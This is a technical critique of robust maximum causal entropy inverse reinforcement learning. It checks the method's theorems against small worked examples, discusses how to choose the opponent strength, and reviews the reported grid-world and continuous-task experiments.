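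Viano and colleagues give no convergence rate for the outer loop, but we can work one out for the game just described. The good state's reward keeps rising, more and more slowly, and the probability that the player takes a2 falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps. After 100 plain gradient steps of size 1, that probability is about 0.001. The loop has only one difference in reward to find in this game, so this rate is a poor guide to its speed on a grid with many states, and an even poorer guide to the speed of Adam.

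### The performance bound

Theorem 3 of Viano and colleagues limits the performance gap of the robust learner when the mixture matches an optimal expert:

gap ≤ ( |R|max / (1−γ)² ) × ( γd + 2(1−α) )

where d is the dynamics distance between T^L and T^E. The derivation compares the ideal learner with the mixture, and then the mixture with the player alone. The ideal learner earns the best possible return in the learner's world, and the mixture earns the expert's return. Theorem 1 already bounds that difference, and this accounts for the term with d.

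The remaining term accounts for the change in return when the opponent is removed. In each state, the action probabilities of the mixture and the player differ by (1−α)(π^opponent − π^player), whose ℓ1 norm is at most 2(1−α). By a standard lemma, the two policies' occupancies then differ by at most 2(1−α)/(1−γ). Multiplying this by |R|max/(1−γ) bounds the difference in return.

When α = 1 the bound reduces to Theorem 1, and any opponent makes the bound worse, as Viano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. For the expert in M(0.2) with α = 0.8, the bound is 76, compared with 36 for the standard method. The actual gap approaches zero, and no gap could exceed 18. So Theorem 3 doesn't show that the robust method is better than the standard one.

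In this example, removing the opponent is a gain, but the derivation counts it as a further loss. The mixture earns 5.4, which is 3.6 less than the ideal learner's 9, and the player recovers that 3.6 when the opponent is removed. The theorem adds the sizes of these two changes when it should subtract one from the other.

There is a more direct way to compare the methods. When both methods match the expert, the mixture and the standard learner have the same occupancy and therefore the same true return. Hence

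robust return − standard return = return of the player alone − return of the mixture

with all the returns measured in the learner's world under the true reward. The robust learner does better exactly when the opponent's interference lowered the true return.

The opponent tries to lower the return under θ, so it will usually lower the true return too if the moves that are harmful under θ are also harmful under the true reward. This condition fails in the wrong solution for M(0.4), where the mixture earns 1.8 and removing the opponent reduces that to −3. Theorem 3 also covers such cases, so it can't guarantee an improvement. Such a guarantee would need an assumption that ties θ to the true reward, and matching the demonstrations isn't enough.

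### How far the game is from the full robust problem

Theorem 7 of Viano and colleagues is meant to limit how far the value of the game exceeds that of the full robust problem. With d now standing for the distance between the two worst cases, it states that

difference ≤ ( 2|R|max / (1−γ)² ) × min{ κ√d / (1−γ), κ²d / (1−γ)² }

with κ as in Lemma 1, and the reward θ in place of the true one. The proof bounds the difference in value by a multiple of the distance between the two soft-optimal policies, which Lemma 1 then limits.

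A small example shows the problem with leaving the direct effect of the dynamics out of the proof. It has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward −1, each with two identical actions that leave the agent where it is. The soft-optimal policy chooses evenly between the two actions under any worst case, so the distance between policies is zero. But the full adversary can move the agent from the good state to the bad one, and the opponent can't. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.8, the good state is worth about 12.9 less against the full adversary than against the opponent.

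The final bound is about 1,560 in this example, so it still holds. It can fail in a world with only one action per state and very small rewards, though the game is trivial there. Even where it holds, the bound is loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9, it is informative only if the opponent strength is below about 0.0004, assuming that the two worst cases are as far apart as that strength allows. The simulation lemma bound from the previous section remains informative up to about 0.11.

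### What the fitted reward means

The algorithm returns the player's policy, but someone might want to keep θ as a record of what the expert was trying to do. That is risky, because θ fits the demonstrations only in combination with the opponent. To separate the two, define a shifted reward

r(s) = θ(s) + γ(1−α) min_a E_a[V]

where V is the solution of the game and E_a[V] is the expected next value after action a in the learner's world. The equations for the game become

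V(s) = log Σ_a exp( r(s) + αγE_a[V] )

π^player(a|s) = exp( r(s) + αγE_a[V] − V(s) )

These are the ordinary soft Bellman equations with reward r and discount factor αγ. The player's policy is therefore exactly the soft-optimal policy in the learner's world for the shifted reward and the smaller discount factor. Planning with θ alone generally gives a different policy.

θ stays finite, for example, when the expert acts in M(0.2) and the opponent is slightly weaker, with α = 0.9. To match the expert, the player must take a1 8/9 of the time, and θ makes the good state worth about 0.257 more than the bad one. Different ways of using the result give the following policies.

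| Reward used for planning | Discount factor | Probability of a1 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted reward r | 0.81 | 0.889 | 7.0 |
| θ | 0.9 | 0.910 | 7.4 |
| θ | 0.81 | 0.749 | 4.5 |

Planning with θ and the ordinary discount factor works slightly better here than using the player's policy, because the player assumes that its choice takes effect only 90% of the time and is therefore a little less careful. In the example with the mountain and valley roads, however, planning with θ alone discards the caution the game produced. The shift adds 1.8 to the reward of the valley road and nothing to that of the mountain road, where the opponent could send the agent into the ravine. Without it, the learner takes the mountain road 67% of the time instead of 33%.

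The shifted reward isn't suitable for reuse in a third environment either, because V depends on the learner's dynamics and on α, so a new car would need its own calculation, with or without an opponent. The size of θ also depends on the assumed opponent. The true difference between the good and bad states is 2. For the same expert in M(0.2), the fitted difference is 0.154 with no opponent and 0.257 with α = 0.9, and it grows without limit with α = 0.8.

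Other parts of θ may not depend on the demonstrations at all. Every policy in the three-state world spends 10% of its discounted time in the start state, so the gradient there is always zero and that state's reward keeps its initial value. This is harmless in M(0), because the agent can never return to the start. In a world where the agent can return, an initial value of 1 could make returning to the start look much better than staying in the good state. This problem can't be detected from the fit to the expert's occupancy, which would be equally exact for any initial value.

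## Choosing the size of the uncertainty set

We have to choose α before running the algorithm, because the opponent strength 1−α is an input that the algorithm doesn't adjust. In the three-state world, we can calculate the learner's return for every α and see how much a wrong choice reduces that return.

### The performance gap for every α

As before, the learner is in M(0), the expert always takes a1 in M(0.2), and γ = 0.9. Assume for now that the algorithm finds the correct solution, in which the opponent always takes a2. If the player takes a1 with probability p, the mixture policy takes it with probability αp. This has to equal 0.8, the probability with which the expert reached the good state, so

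p = 0.8/α

No probability exceeds 1, so an exact match needs an α of at least 0.8. Acting alone in M(0), the player earns 9(2p − 1), and the ideal learner earns 9. The difference is

gap = ( 2γ/(1−γ) ) × (α − 0.8)/α = 18(α − 0.8)/α

The gap is 3.6 at α = 1 (the standard method), 2.0 at α = 0.9 and zero at α = 0.8. Viano and colleagues state in their Theorem 4 that the gap is γd/(1−γ) at α = 1, as found earlier, and zero at α = 1 − d/2.

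A rough guess is quite useful here, since an opponent of half the right strength already removes 44% of the gap, but how useful it is depends on the world. In the leaking world from the section on the standard method, a1 means "stay in the good state", and for the expert it fails with probability 0.2 at every step instead of only once. The player must again take a1 with probability 0.8/α, but now it can leave the good state for ever at any step. The gap is 18x/(0.1 + 0.9x), where x = 1 − 0.8/α is the probability of leaving at each step.

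| α | Player's probability of a1 | Gap in the three-state world | Gap in the leaking world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 12.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 2.8 | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | approaches 1 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |

In the leaking world, an opponent with half the right strength removes only 22% of the gap. To bring the gap below 1, α must be under about 0.847 in the three-state world and under about 0.805 in the leaking one. So when mistakes can recur, making the opponent slightly too weak loses much of the benefit.

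When α is below 0.8, the mixture can't match the expert while the opponent takes a2. With α = 0.7, the mixture spends at most 63% of its time in the good state, while the expert spent 72% there. Each gradient step of size 1 then raises the good state's reward by at least 0.09, so the reward grows without limit. The player's policy still tends towards always taking a1, so the gap tends to zero, as it does at α = 0.8.

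This example can't show the downside of too much caution, because a2 always leads to the bad state and so is never the safer choice.

Setting α below 0.4 causes a different problem, because the solution with the reversed reward, which the previous section found for the expert in M(0.4), then exists for this expert too. At α = 0.3, the opponent can take a1 all the time and the player a third of the time, so the mixture takes a1 with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8. This matches the expert exactly, but the player's true return is −3 and the gap is 12. Gradient descent from zero rewards reaches this solution if the opponent breaks its first tie in favour of a1.

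### Half the dynamics distance

For practical use, Viano and colleagues suggest choosing

1−α ≈ d(T^L, T̂^E)/2

where T̂^E is a rough estimate of the expert dynamics. Their aim is the smallest uncertainty set that contains T^E, and they get the factor of one half by treating the contamination set as an ℓ1 ball of radius 2(1−α). In their grid worlds, the rule says that the opponent strength should be roughly the difference between the learner's noise level and the expert's.

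The rule is exact for the learner in M(0), where every action is deterministic, but slightly off when the learner's own actions can fail. For a learner in M(0.1) and an expert in M(0.2), d is 0.2 and the rule gives α = 0.9. But the mixture reaches the good state with probability 0.9αp, so the gap disappears at α = 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. This is also the largest α for which the contamination set contains the expert's world. At α = 0.9, the player takes a1 about 98.8% of the time and the gap is 0.2.

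The distance is also the same if the learner and expert swap environments, so the rule gives the same value in both cases. With the learner in M(0.2) and the expert in M(0), d is 0.4 and the rule again gives 0.8. No opponent is needed there, since the standard method already tends towards the best policy in the learner's world. The rule still adds one, which happens to do no harm in this case.

A more basic difficulty is that the rule needs an estimate of T^E, but the reason for using a robust method was that the learner doesn't know T^E. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that the right α depends on such an estimate. They point to earlier work that infers the expert's dynamics from demonstrations or additional information, and offer the robust method as a supplement that covers the remaining error in these estimates.

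The half-distance rule is usable despite this circularity because it needs only one number, not the whole transition function. An engineer might know that the demonstrator's car takes about a fifth longer to stop but be unable to simulate it in every situation. A learner with a good estimate of T^E could instead run standard MCE IRL in the estimated world and transfer the reward, which worked well in the earlier three-state example. The half-distance rule is therefore most useful when the estimate is good enough to indicate how far apart the two worlds are but too poor for inferring a reward.

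### A second recommendation, for experts who can't be matched

Viano and colleagues also derive an α from theory. Theorem 3 gives no reason to use an opponent, but it assumes an exact match. In a footnote they say that the robust method has the better bound, for a suitable α, when the learner can't match the expert. Theorem 9 is meant to support this. Write T* for the transitions that the adversary contributes, so that the player faces αT^L + (1−α)T*, and d* for the dynamics distance between T* and T^E. As before, d is the distance between T^L and T^E. The theorem states that

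gap ≤ ( |R|max/(1−γ)² ) × { γd + d_pol + γ[ αd + (1−α)d* ] + 2γ(1−α)² }

where d_pol is the distance between the expert's policy and the player's.

The proof follows that of Theorem 3 but adds a step, because the expert and the mixture no longer have equal returns. This step introduces d_pol, which accounts for the difference in policies, and the expression in square brackets, which accounts for the difference in dynamics. The last term again comes from comparing the mixture with the player acting alone.

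Corollary 2 then looks for the α that makes the bound smallest. It treats d_pol and T* as fixed, although both can change with α. Setting the derivative of the remaining terms to zero gives

α = min( 1, 1 − d/4 + d*/4 )

The opponent should be stronger the further the expert's dynamics are from the learner's, and weaker the further the expert's dynamics are from the adversary's, which Viano and colleagues find intuitive.

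However, the squared term is a mistake. Running the mixture policy in the learner's world is equivalent to running the player's policy under αT^L + (1−α)T*. The distance between these dynamics and T^L is exactly (1−α) times the distance between T* and T^L, as the proof says at step (c). Step (d) then replaces the distance between T* and T^L with 2(1−α). But 2(1−α) is the limit for the whole mixture αT^L + (1−α)T*, so the proof counts the factor 1−α twice. T* itself can be as far as 2 from T^L. It is that far away in the three-state world, where the opponent sends the agent to the bad state and a1 would have led to the good one. (If T* instead stood for the whole mixture, step (d) would be right, but the equivalence at the start of the argument would fail.)

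The leaking world shows that step (d) is false, not just badly justified. With α = 0.8, γ = 0.9 and |R|max = 1, the squared term gives a bound of 90 × 0.08 = 7.2 on how much removing the opponent can change the player's return. But the mixture earns −2.9 and the return of the player alone approaches 10, so the change approaches 12.9. The corrected term, 2γ(1−α), gives a bound of 36.

With this correction the recommendation disappears. Apart from d_pol, the part of the bound that depends on α is now proportional to

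2(1−α) + αd + (1−α)d*

Raising α changes this at the rate d − d* − 2, which is never positive because d is at most 2. So the bound is smallest at α = 1, with no opponent. The same holds if we stop at step (c), before replacing the distance between T* and T^L with its maximum of 2. The rate is then d − d* − d(T*, T^L), which can't be positive by the triangle inequality. The bound can be smaller with an opponent only if the opponent brings the player's policy closer to the expert's, and the theorem doesn't give conditions under which that happens.

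Even as printed, Corollary 2 gives little support to the half-distance rule. It never allows an opponent strength above d/4, which is half of what the rule gives. In the grid worlds, it allows no opponent at all (α = 1) for any pair of noise levels that Viano and colleagues test, because d* is always larger than d. The expert's noise there is at most 0.2, so two different moves from the same cell lead to distributions at least 1.6 apart. The opponent's T* is the same whichever move the player chooses, so it must be at least 0.8 away from one of the two. The distance d between learner and expert is never more than 0.4.

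### What an estimate of the expert's dynamics needs

The remaining option is the half-distance rule, which requires an estimate of the dynamics distance. This distance is a maximum over all state-action pairs, so estimating it statistically requires observed transitions for every action in every state. Demonstrations are a poor source of these, even when they record actions, because an optimal expert usually takes the same action each time it visits a state, and the data then contain no transitions for the other actions. In the three-state world, the demonstrations would never include a2.

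Estimated distances also tend to be too large, because random variation in the data looks like a difference between the worlds. Suppose the expert's and learner's worlds are identical 10 × 10 grids with four moves and 5% noise, and someone records 100 transitions for each of the 400 state-action pairs and compares the observed frequencies with T^L. The average ℓ1 distance for a pair is about 0.11, and the largest of the 400 is typically around 0.24. The half-distance rule would give an opponent strength of about 0.12, when the correct value is zero.

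Estimating α from the smallest ratio T^E/T^L, which determines membership in the contamination set, would be worse. Most of the 100 cells never appear among 100 transitions from the same state-action pair, so the smallest estimated ratio is zero and no positive α qualifies.

Prior knowledge can replace much of this data. If the two cars differ only in their brakes, one number describes the mismatch, and the engineer might find it on a specification sheet. The engineer could then compute d by simulating both braking strengths.

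### How robust reinforcement learning sizes its sets

Researchers in robust planning face a similar choice when they estimate transition probabilities from data, and they have developed several ways to make it. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, look for the smallest set for which the worst-case return is a lower bound on the true return with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If this bound is low, the policy may do badly, and the people in charge may prefer to collect more data or keep the existing policy.

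The usual method builds a confidence region around the observed frequencies p̄. For a state-action pair with n observed transitions, the set contains every distribution p with

‖p − p̄‖₁ ≤ √( (2/n) log( |S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted probability of error over all pairs together. The factor 2^|S| makes the required n grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. There are also more pairs to observe in a larger world, so the whole dataset must grow about quadratically.

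In the 10 × 10 grid with δ = 0.05, 100 transitions per state-action pair give a radius of 1.25, while the largest possible distance is 2. A radius of 0.1 requires about 15,700 transitions per pair, or 6.3 million in total. Petrik and Russell also derive a smaller region for cases in which the order of the states by value is known. It replaces 2^|S| with |S|, so a radius of 0.1 in the grid requires only about 2,700 transitions per pair.

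Their Bayesian alternative starts from a prior over the transition probabilities and draws samples from the posterior. The set for each state-action pair is centred on the posterior mean. Its radius is the smallest that leaves at most δ/(|S||A|) of the posterior probability outside the set, and can be found by sorting the samples by their distance from the centre.

One of their examples has three states, one action and ten observed transitions, of which 3 went to the first state, 2 to the second and 5 to the third. At 90% confidence, the formula above gives a radius of 1.05. With the uniform prior they use, the Bayesian radius is about 0.6. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), an earlier paper on this approach, also concludes that Bayesian sets can give much tighter lower bounds than methods that assume no distribution.

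Petrik and Russell then drop the requirement that the set contain the true dynamics with high probability. A confidence region gives a guarantee for every policy and value function at once, but the guarantee only has to hold for the value function of the policy the planner ends up with. A set is safe for a value function if the worst case in the set is no better than the true dynamics for that function. Their algorithm, RSVF, starts with a set that is safe for one guess at the value function and solves the robust problem. If the set isn't safe for the value function that results, RSVF enlarges it to be safe for that function as well as the earlier ones, and solves again.

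*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places its uncertainty sets on the values of actions instead of on transition probabilities, and sizes an ellipsoid to cover a chosen share of the sampled values.

A larger body of recent work treats the radius as given and studies how much data the planner needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) with the first bounds on the required sample size for rectangular sets based on total variation, KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), the learner draws N samples from every state-action pair, centres the set on the estimated transition frequencies and runs robust value iteration. The paper studies how large N must be for the resulting policy to be close to the best robust policy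 for the true centre. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the optimal sample size for total-variation sets when the goal is the long-run average reward. It also assumes a simulator that the learner can query for any state-action pair.

The radius σ affects these sample sizes in different ways. *ORVIT* (2025), which removes the need for a simulator, reports that the number of samples required for chi-squared sets grows linearly with σ. For KL sets, it cites a bound for fixed datasets that is proportional to 1/σ², so the sample size needed for the guarantee rises as the set shrinks. None of these results shows how to choose σ. They would help a learner that had already chosen σ and needed to estimate the centre of the set, but the learner in robust MCE IRL knows the centre T^L exactly and still needs a radius.

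### What state-only demonstrations can tell the learner

Almost none of these methods works with the data that robust MCE IRL assumes. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways of getting data: querying a simulator, acting in the environment, and receiving a fixed dataset of past experience. The learner in robust MCE IRL has only a fixed dataset without actions, so it can't count transitions by state and action, as confidence regions require. RSVF and the sets over action values also need a known reward, which the learner is trying to find.

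The Bayesian approach could in principle be adapted, since Petrik and Russell accept any model that can produce posterior samples. The probability of an observed move from s to s′ is

Σ_a π^E(a|s) T^E(s′|s,a)

where π^E is the expert's policy. A model would therefore need a prior over the expert's policy as well as the dynamics, and the data may not separate the two. In the three-state world, the demonstrations fix only the product (1−ε) × π^E(a1|start) = 0.8. Suppose the prior for ε is uniform between 0 and 0.5 and the prior for the expert's probability of a1 is uniform between 0 and 1. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the posterior for ε is then spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.2, with a median of about 0.106.

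The demonstrations do rule out every ε above 0.2, though, since no expert could reach the good state 80% of the time if a1 failed more often than that. The corresponding α, 0.8, is the value that removes the gap. This suggests that α can be chosen without an estimate of T^E, by lowering it as far as possible while the mixture can still match the expert. This method also gives the right value in the leaking world and for the learner in M(0.1). For the expert who is more reliable than the learner, no α gives a match, so there is no reason to add an opponent.

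Viano and colleagues don't propose or test this way of choosing α, and it has clear weaknesses. It assumes that as many of the expert's visits to bad states as possible were accidents. An expert in M(0) who deliberately took a2 a fifth of the time would produce the same data and the same α. In a larger world, a single state from which the expert never strayed could force α back to 1, because the opponent interferes with the same probability in every state, including those where the expert's controls never failed.

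Even a set certain to contain T^E would guarantee less here than in ordinary robust planning. There, the agent acts in the unknown dynamics, so a set that contains them gives a lower bound on its true return. In robust MCE IRL, the learner acts in T^L, which it already knows, and the worst case is computed under the fitted reward θ. A 95% confidence set for T^E therefore doesn't give a 95% guarantee on the learner's true return.

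## What the experiments show

Viano and colleagues test robust MCE IRL on six discrete environments: four grid worlds, a fifth whose reward has only three features, and ObjectWorld, an existing benchmark in which a neural network represents the reward. A seventh environment has continuous states and actions and needs a different algorithm.

### Grids with random jumps

Each discrete environment is a square grid in which the agent can step in four directions. In the reference world every step works. A noise level of ε adds the random jumps described earlier:

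T_ε = (1−ε) T_ref + ε × (uniform over all cells)

The expert's noise is 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, and the learner's is 0, 0.05 or 0.1, which makes 15 pairs per environment. The dynamics distance for a pair is

d = 2(1 − 1/|S|) |ε_L − ε_E|

where |S| is the number of cells.

In the four main grid worlds, each cell has a reward of −100, −1 or 0. In ObjectWorld, a cell's reward is −2 if it is within three cells of an object with a blue outer colour, 0 if it is also within two cells of an object with a green outer colour, and −1 otherwise. The objects also have an inner colour, a distractor that doesn't affect the reward. Viano and colleagues shifted the original benchmark's rewards so that none is positive, and added a goal state and features that record whether the agent has reached it.

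The learner trains for 200 Adam steps, with γ = 0.99 in the grid worlds and 0.7 in ObjectWorld. The player then acts alone in the learner's world, starting from a random cell, and its score is the average true return over 1,000 × |S| simulated runs. The plots show this score alongside those of standard MCE IRL and the optimal policy for the true reward. The optimal policy is labeled "expert", although it acts in the learner's world and didn't produce the demonstrations.

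### Noisier experts

The paper reports returns only as curves. As the expert's noise rises above the learner's, the return of standard MCE IRL falls steadily. With a well-chosen α, the robust learner's return falls much less and stays closer to the ideal. Viano and colleagues report this pattern in all six discrete environments.

As in the three-state world, the cause is that the standard learner chooses actions that reproduce the expert's accidents. A rough calculation shows how much this can lower its return. On a 10 × 10 grid, an expert with noise 0.2 lands by accident on any particular cell in about 0.2% of its steps. If that cell is worth −100, a noiseless learner that matches the expert's occupancy has to go there equally often, which lowers its discounted return by about 20 for each such cell when γ = 0.99. In the first grid world with a noiseless learner, the labels on the return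 axis run from −300 to −150, so a few dangerous cells would account for a large part of that range.

Viano and colleagues describe the standard method's decline as in line with their theory. It is consistent with Theorem 1, but these experiments could hardly have contradicted the theorem, because at γ = 0.99 its bound is informative only when d is below 0.02. The smallest mismatch in the experiments has a d of about 0.1, and for that mismatch the bound on the gap in the first grid world is about 99,000.

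The plots may not show the discounted returns used in the theory. No reward in ObjectWorld is below −2, so with γ = 0.7 no discounted return can be below about −6.7, but the axis labels in some ObjectWorld plots go down to −10. The plots probably show undiscounted totals. If so, and if the "expert" policy was computed with γ = 0.7, it may not be the best possible policy by the plotted measure.

In the three-feature grid world, the features mark two types of danger and whether the state is non-terminal, with true weights of −2, −6 and −1. The learner matches three totals instead of the occupancy of every cell. This makes a match easier to find, but accidents are still a problem because an expert's total for danger is high even when noise caused the danger. Viano and colleagues report that the robust method significantly outperforms the standard one here too, though again they give only curves.

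### One α for each plot

The main figure shows the robust method with whichever α performed best out of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95. Each plot fixes the learner's noise and uses one α for all five experts. The table lists the reported values, and its last row gives the value the half-distance rule would recommend for the noisiest expert.

| Environment | Learner noise 0 | Learner noise 0.05 | Learner noise 0.1 |
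|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world 1 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Grid world 2 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Grid world 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Grid world 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| ObjectWorld | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Three-feature grid | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Half-distance rule, expert noise 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

The results in the first grid world match the rule exactly. In ten of the 18 plots, the reported opponent is weaker than the one the rule gives. This is unsurprising because the same α must be used for all five experts, and most of them differ less from the learner.

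Picking the best α afterwards gives the robust method an advantage that a real learner wouldn't have, because the choice depends on the true return and the learner doesn't know the true reward. Random error in the simulations is a much smaller concern. A 10 × 10 grid would get 100,000 runs per policy, so even if single returns had a standard deviation of 100, the average would have a standard error of about 0.3.

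The appendix shows the curves for every α, and a poor choice seems to hurt performance considerably in some environments. For ObjectWorld with learner noise 0.1, the axis labels run from −7 to −5 in the plot of the standard method and the best α, but from −10 to −6 in the plot of all the values. Both plots include the standard method, so the lower range is presumably needed for the other values of α. If so, some robust learners did worse than the standard learner did with any expert.

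Viano and colleagues examine the opponent's strength more closely in the first grid world, setting learner noise to 0.05 and α to 1, 0.95 and 0.9. With no opponent (α = 1), performance declines roughly linearly as the mismatch grows. With α = 0.95 the decline starts only once the expert's noise exceeds 0.1, and with α = 0.9 once it exceeds 0.15. Under the half-distance rule, these are the noise levels above which each opponent would be too weak.

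This is the best evidence for the rule, but it is coarse. The experts' noise levels are 0.05 apart, so only two points, at 0.15 and 0.2, show the decline for α = 0.9. The experiment also can't distinguish the rule from the exact condition for membership in the contamination set, which requires almost the same α for these pairs (about 0.948 instead of 0.95, and 0.896 instead of 0.9, on a 10 × 10 grid).

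### Experts more reliable than the learner

When the expert's world is less noisy than the learner's, the robust method sometimes does slightly worse than the standard one. Viano and colleagues point to this in three plots, two for the first grid world (learner noise 0.05 and 0.1) and one for ObjectWorld (learner noise 0.1). They attribute the worse performance to the "overly conservative nature" of robust training.

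A second possible explanation is that the uncertainty set doesn't contain these experts' dynamics. The table below gives the largest α for which the contamination set contains the expert's dynamics on a 10 × 10 grid, calculated from the smallest ratio T^E/T^L.

| Expert noise | Learner noise 0 | Learner noise 0.05 | Learner noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | none |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 |
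| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

In three of the 15 pairs, the expert is less noisy than the learner, and no α in the experiments is low enough to cover any of these pairs. The half-distance rule still gives an α of 0.95 or 0.9 for them.

However, the robust method does well with the noisier experts even though they are outside the smaller set that the game covers, so membership in that set can't alone explain the results.

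The direction of the mismatch is a better explanation. Suppose the learner's noise is 0.1, α = 0.9, and the opponent picks a different move from the player at a given state-action pair. If the expert's noise is 0.2, the ℓ1 distance between the dynamics the player faces and the expert's dynamics is about 0.2, the same as without an opponent. The opponent replaces some successful steps with bad ones, as the expert's noise does, so the player no longer has to produce the accidents itself. If the expert's noise is 0, the learner already has too many accidents to match the expert, and the opponent adds more, raising the distance from about 0.2 to 0.38.

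There is some evidence for each explanation. In their study of opponent strength, Viano and colleagues report that α = 0.9 does worse than α = 0.95 at every expert noise level from 0 to 0.1. That range includes the case where the expert's noise equals the learner's. There is no mismatch in that case, so the loss must come from an opponent that is too strong.

On the other hand, the paper reports no loss for the first grid world with a noiseless learner. That plot uses the strongest opponent, α = 0.8, and its least noisy expert matches the learner exactly. If excessive caution alone explained the losses, one would expect a loss there too. All three plots with a reported loss include experts who are more reliable than the learner. A table of returns at equal noise levels would help to separate the effect of caution from the effect of more reliable experts, but the paper doesn't have one.

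The standard method's performance changes when learner and expert swap worlds, although the bound in Theorem 1 does not. Across the full set of plots, Viano and colleagues describe performance with more reliable experts as generally "stable and good" for α = 1, 0.95 and 0.9. This fits the result in the swapped three-state worlds, where the standard learner approached the best policy available to it.

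When no match exists, the final policy may also depend on when training stops, since the rewards can keep growing as long as training continues. The grid-world experiments use Adam with a step size of 0.5, which usually moves each state's reward by at most about 0.5 per step, or about 100 over 200 steps.

### What the grid worlds leave untested

Uniform noise suits this method because it has the same probability in every state and for every action, and the opponent also interferes with the same probability everywhere. A single number therefore describes the difference between the two environments. Weak brakes, by contrast, matter a great deal close to the car in front and hardly at all on an empty road. An opponent strong enough for the dangerous states would then be too strong everywhere else. None of the grid worlds tests a mismatch that varies by state in this way.

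The comparison also omits a simple alternative, the ordinary optimal policy for the reward that standard MCE IRL infers. This policy needs no α, and in the three-state world it recovered the full return at similar noise levels. Noise of at most 0.2 might well leave the ranking of most cells intact in the grid worlds too, although this is not guaranteed when the reward has to be inferred for a hundred cells. If the ranking is preserved, part of the robust method's advantage comes from comparing it with a learner that imitates the expert's accidents.

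Viano and colleagues compare only learners that don't model the expert's environment, so they leave out methods that first estimate the expert's dynamics. It would have been informative to see how accurate such an estimate must be before the opponent no longer improves the learner's performance.

### A continuous task

The seventh environment, GaussianGrid, has a more purposeful kind of mismatch. The agent starts at the point (0, 1) and has to reach a small region near (1, −1). (The paper gives y a range of 0 to 1, which must be a slip, since the goal is at y ≈ −1.) The reward is

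R(x,y) = −(x−1)² − (y+1)² − 80 exp(−8(x²+y²)) + 10 in the goal region

The exponential term makes the reward very low around the origin, reaching −82 at the origin itself. The straight line from start to goal passes within 0.45 of the origin, where this term lowers the reward by about 16 per step, so a detour is worthwhile. With probability ε, the environment moves the agent towards the origin regardless of its action.

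Value iteration over a table of states isn't possible here, so Viano and colleagues use a robust version of relative entropy IRL. This method samples trajectories and gives more weight to those with a higher inferred reward, so it doesn't require known transition probabilities. The player and the opponent have Gaussian policies and learn by policy gradient. The reward is a weighted sum of seven features, and the true reward can be written exactly in this form, so the choice of features adds no error.

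The noise levels are the same as before, and the results are averages over five random seeds. The robust version outperforms the standard one, with reported α values of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.9 as the learner's noise rises from 0 to 0.1. The paper again gives only curves, which show total cost. For the noiseless learner, the cost axis is logarithmic and covers at least a factor of ten.

GaussianGrid is in one respect the most suitable test of the idea, because the opponent can push the agent towards the origin, much as the environment does. In the grid worlds, the opponent can't imitate the jumps at all. GaussianGrid is also the only environment for which the paper reports repeated training runs. For the discrete environments, it describes a standard deviation over simulated runs, which doesn't measure how much the learned policy would vary if training were repeated. The lack of repeated training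 runs matters most in ObjectWorld, where a neural network has to learn the reward. But GaussianGrid tests a different algorithm, so its results provide little evidence of how reliably Algorithm 1 finds the right reward.

### Later tests

No independent group seems to have published a replication, and no later paper seems to report numbers for robust MCE IRL as a baseline. The original paper links to its code, so the grid-world experiments should be fairly easy to replicate.

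A year later, the same group tested a related algorithm on simulated robots with altered friction and mass in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022). This algorithm learns in a simulator and has to perform in the expert's environment, whereas the earlier experiments measured performance in the learner's own environment, so the later results don't check the earlier ones. The later paper is more explicit about what choosing α requires. Its method trains without access to the deployment environment but needs "minimal access" to it to select an appropriate value.

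Most other work described as robust addresses different problems. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with a dynamics model learned from limited data. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) seeks a policy that still works when the dynamics change after training, and tests this on continuous-control benchmarks.

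## How an oversized set makes the learner too cautious

For any given reward, an opponent that is too strong makes the player in robust MCE IRL plan more cautiously than it needs to. The algorithm then refits the reward until the mixture policy matches the expert. This refit can cancel the caution or make it worse, and it can also make the learner drop behavior that the expert chose deliberately.

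### Cautious planning for a given reward

Suppose an agent has to get from a start to a goal with a value of 10. The short route passes along a ledge, where one action leads to the goal and the other into a pit with a value of −10. The long route takes one more step but is safe. The agent has a choice only at the start and on the ledge, the states along the way give no reward, and γ = 0.9. We ignore the entropy bonus for now.

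With an opponent of strength 1−α, the ledge is worth

0.9 × ( 10α − 10(1−α) ) = 9 − 18(1−α)

The first state of the long route is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 for any α, because the opponent has no harmful move there. Any opponent with strength above 0.05 therefore makes the player take the long route. If the real world has no slips, this lowers the return from 8.1 to 7.29, a loss of 10%.

A stronger opponent makes longer detours look worthwhile. At a strength of 0.2, the ledge's value is 5.4 and the player accepts a detour of up to four extra steps, which reduces the return by up to 34%. Repeated danger has a similar effect because the opponent gets a new chance at every step. If the short route has ten ledge states in a row, each next to a pit, an opponent strength of 0.004 is enough to make the player take a one-step detour.

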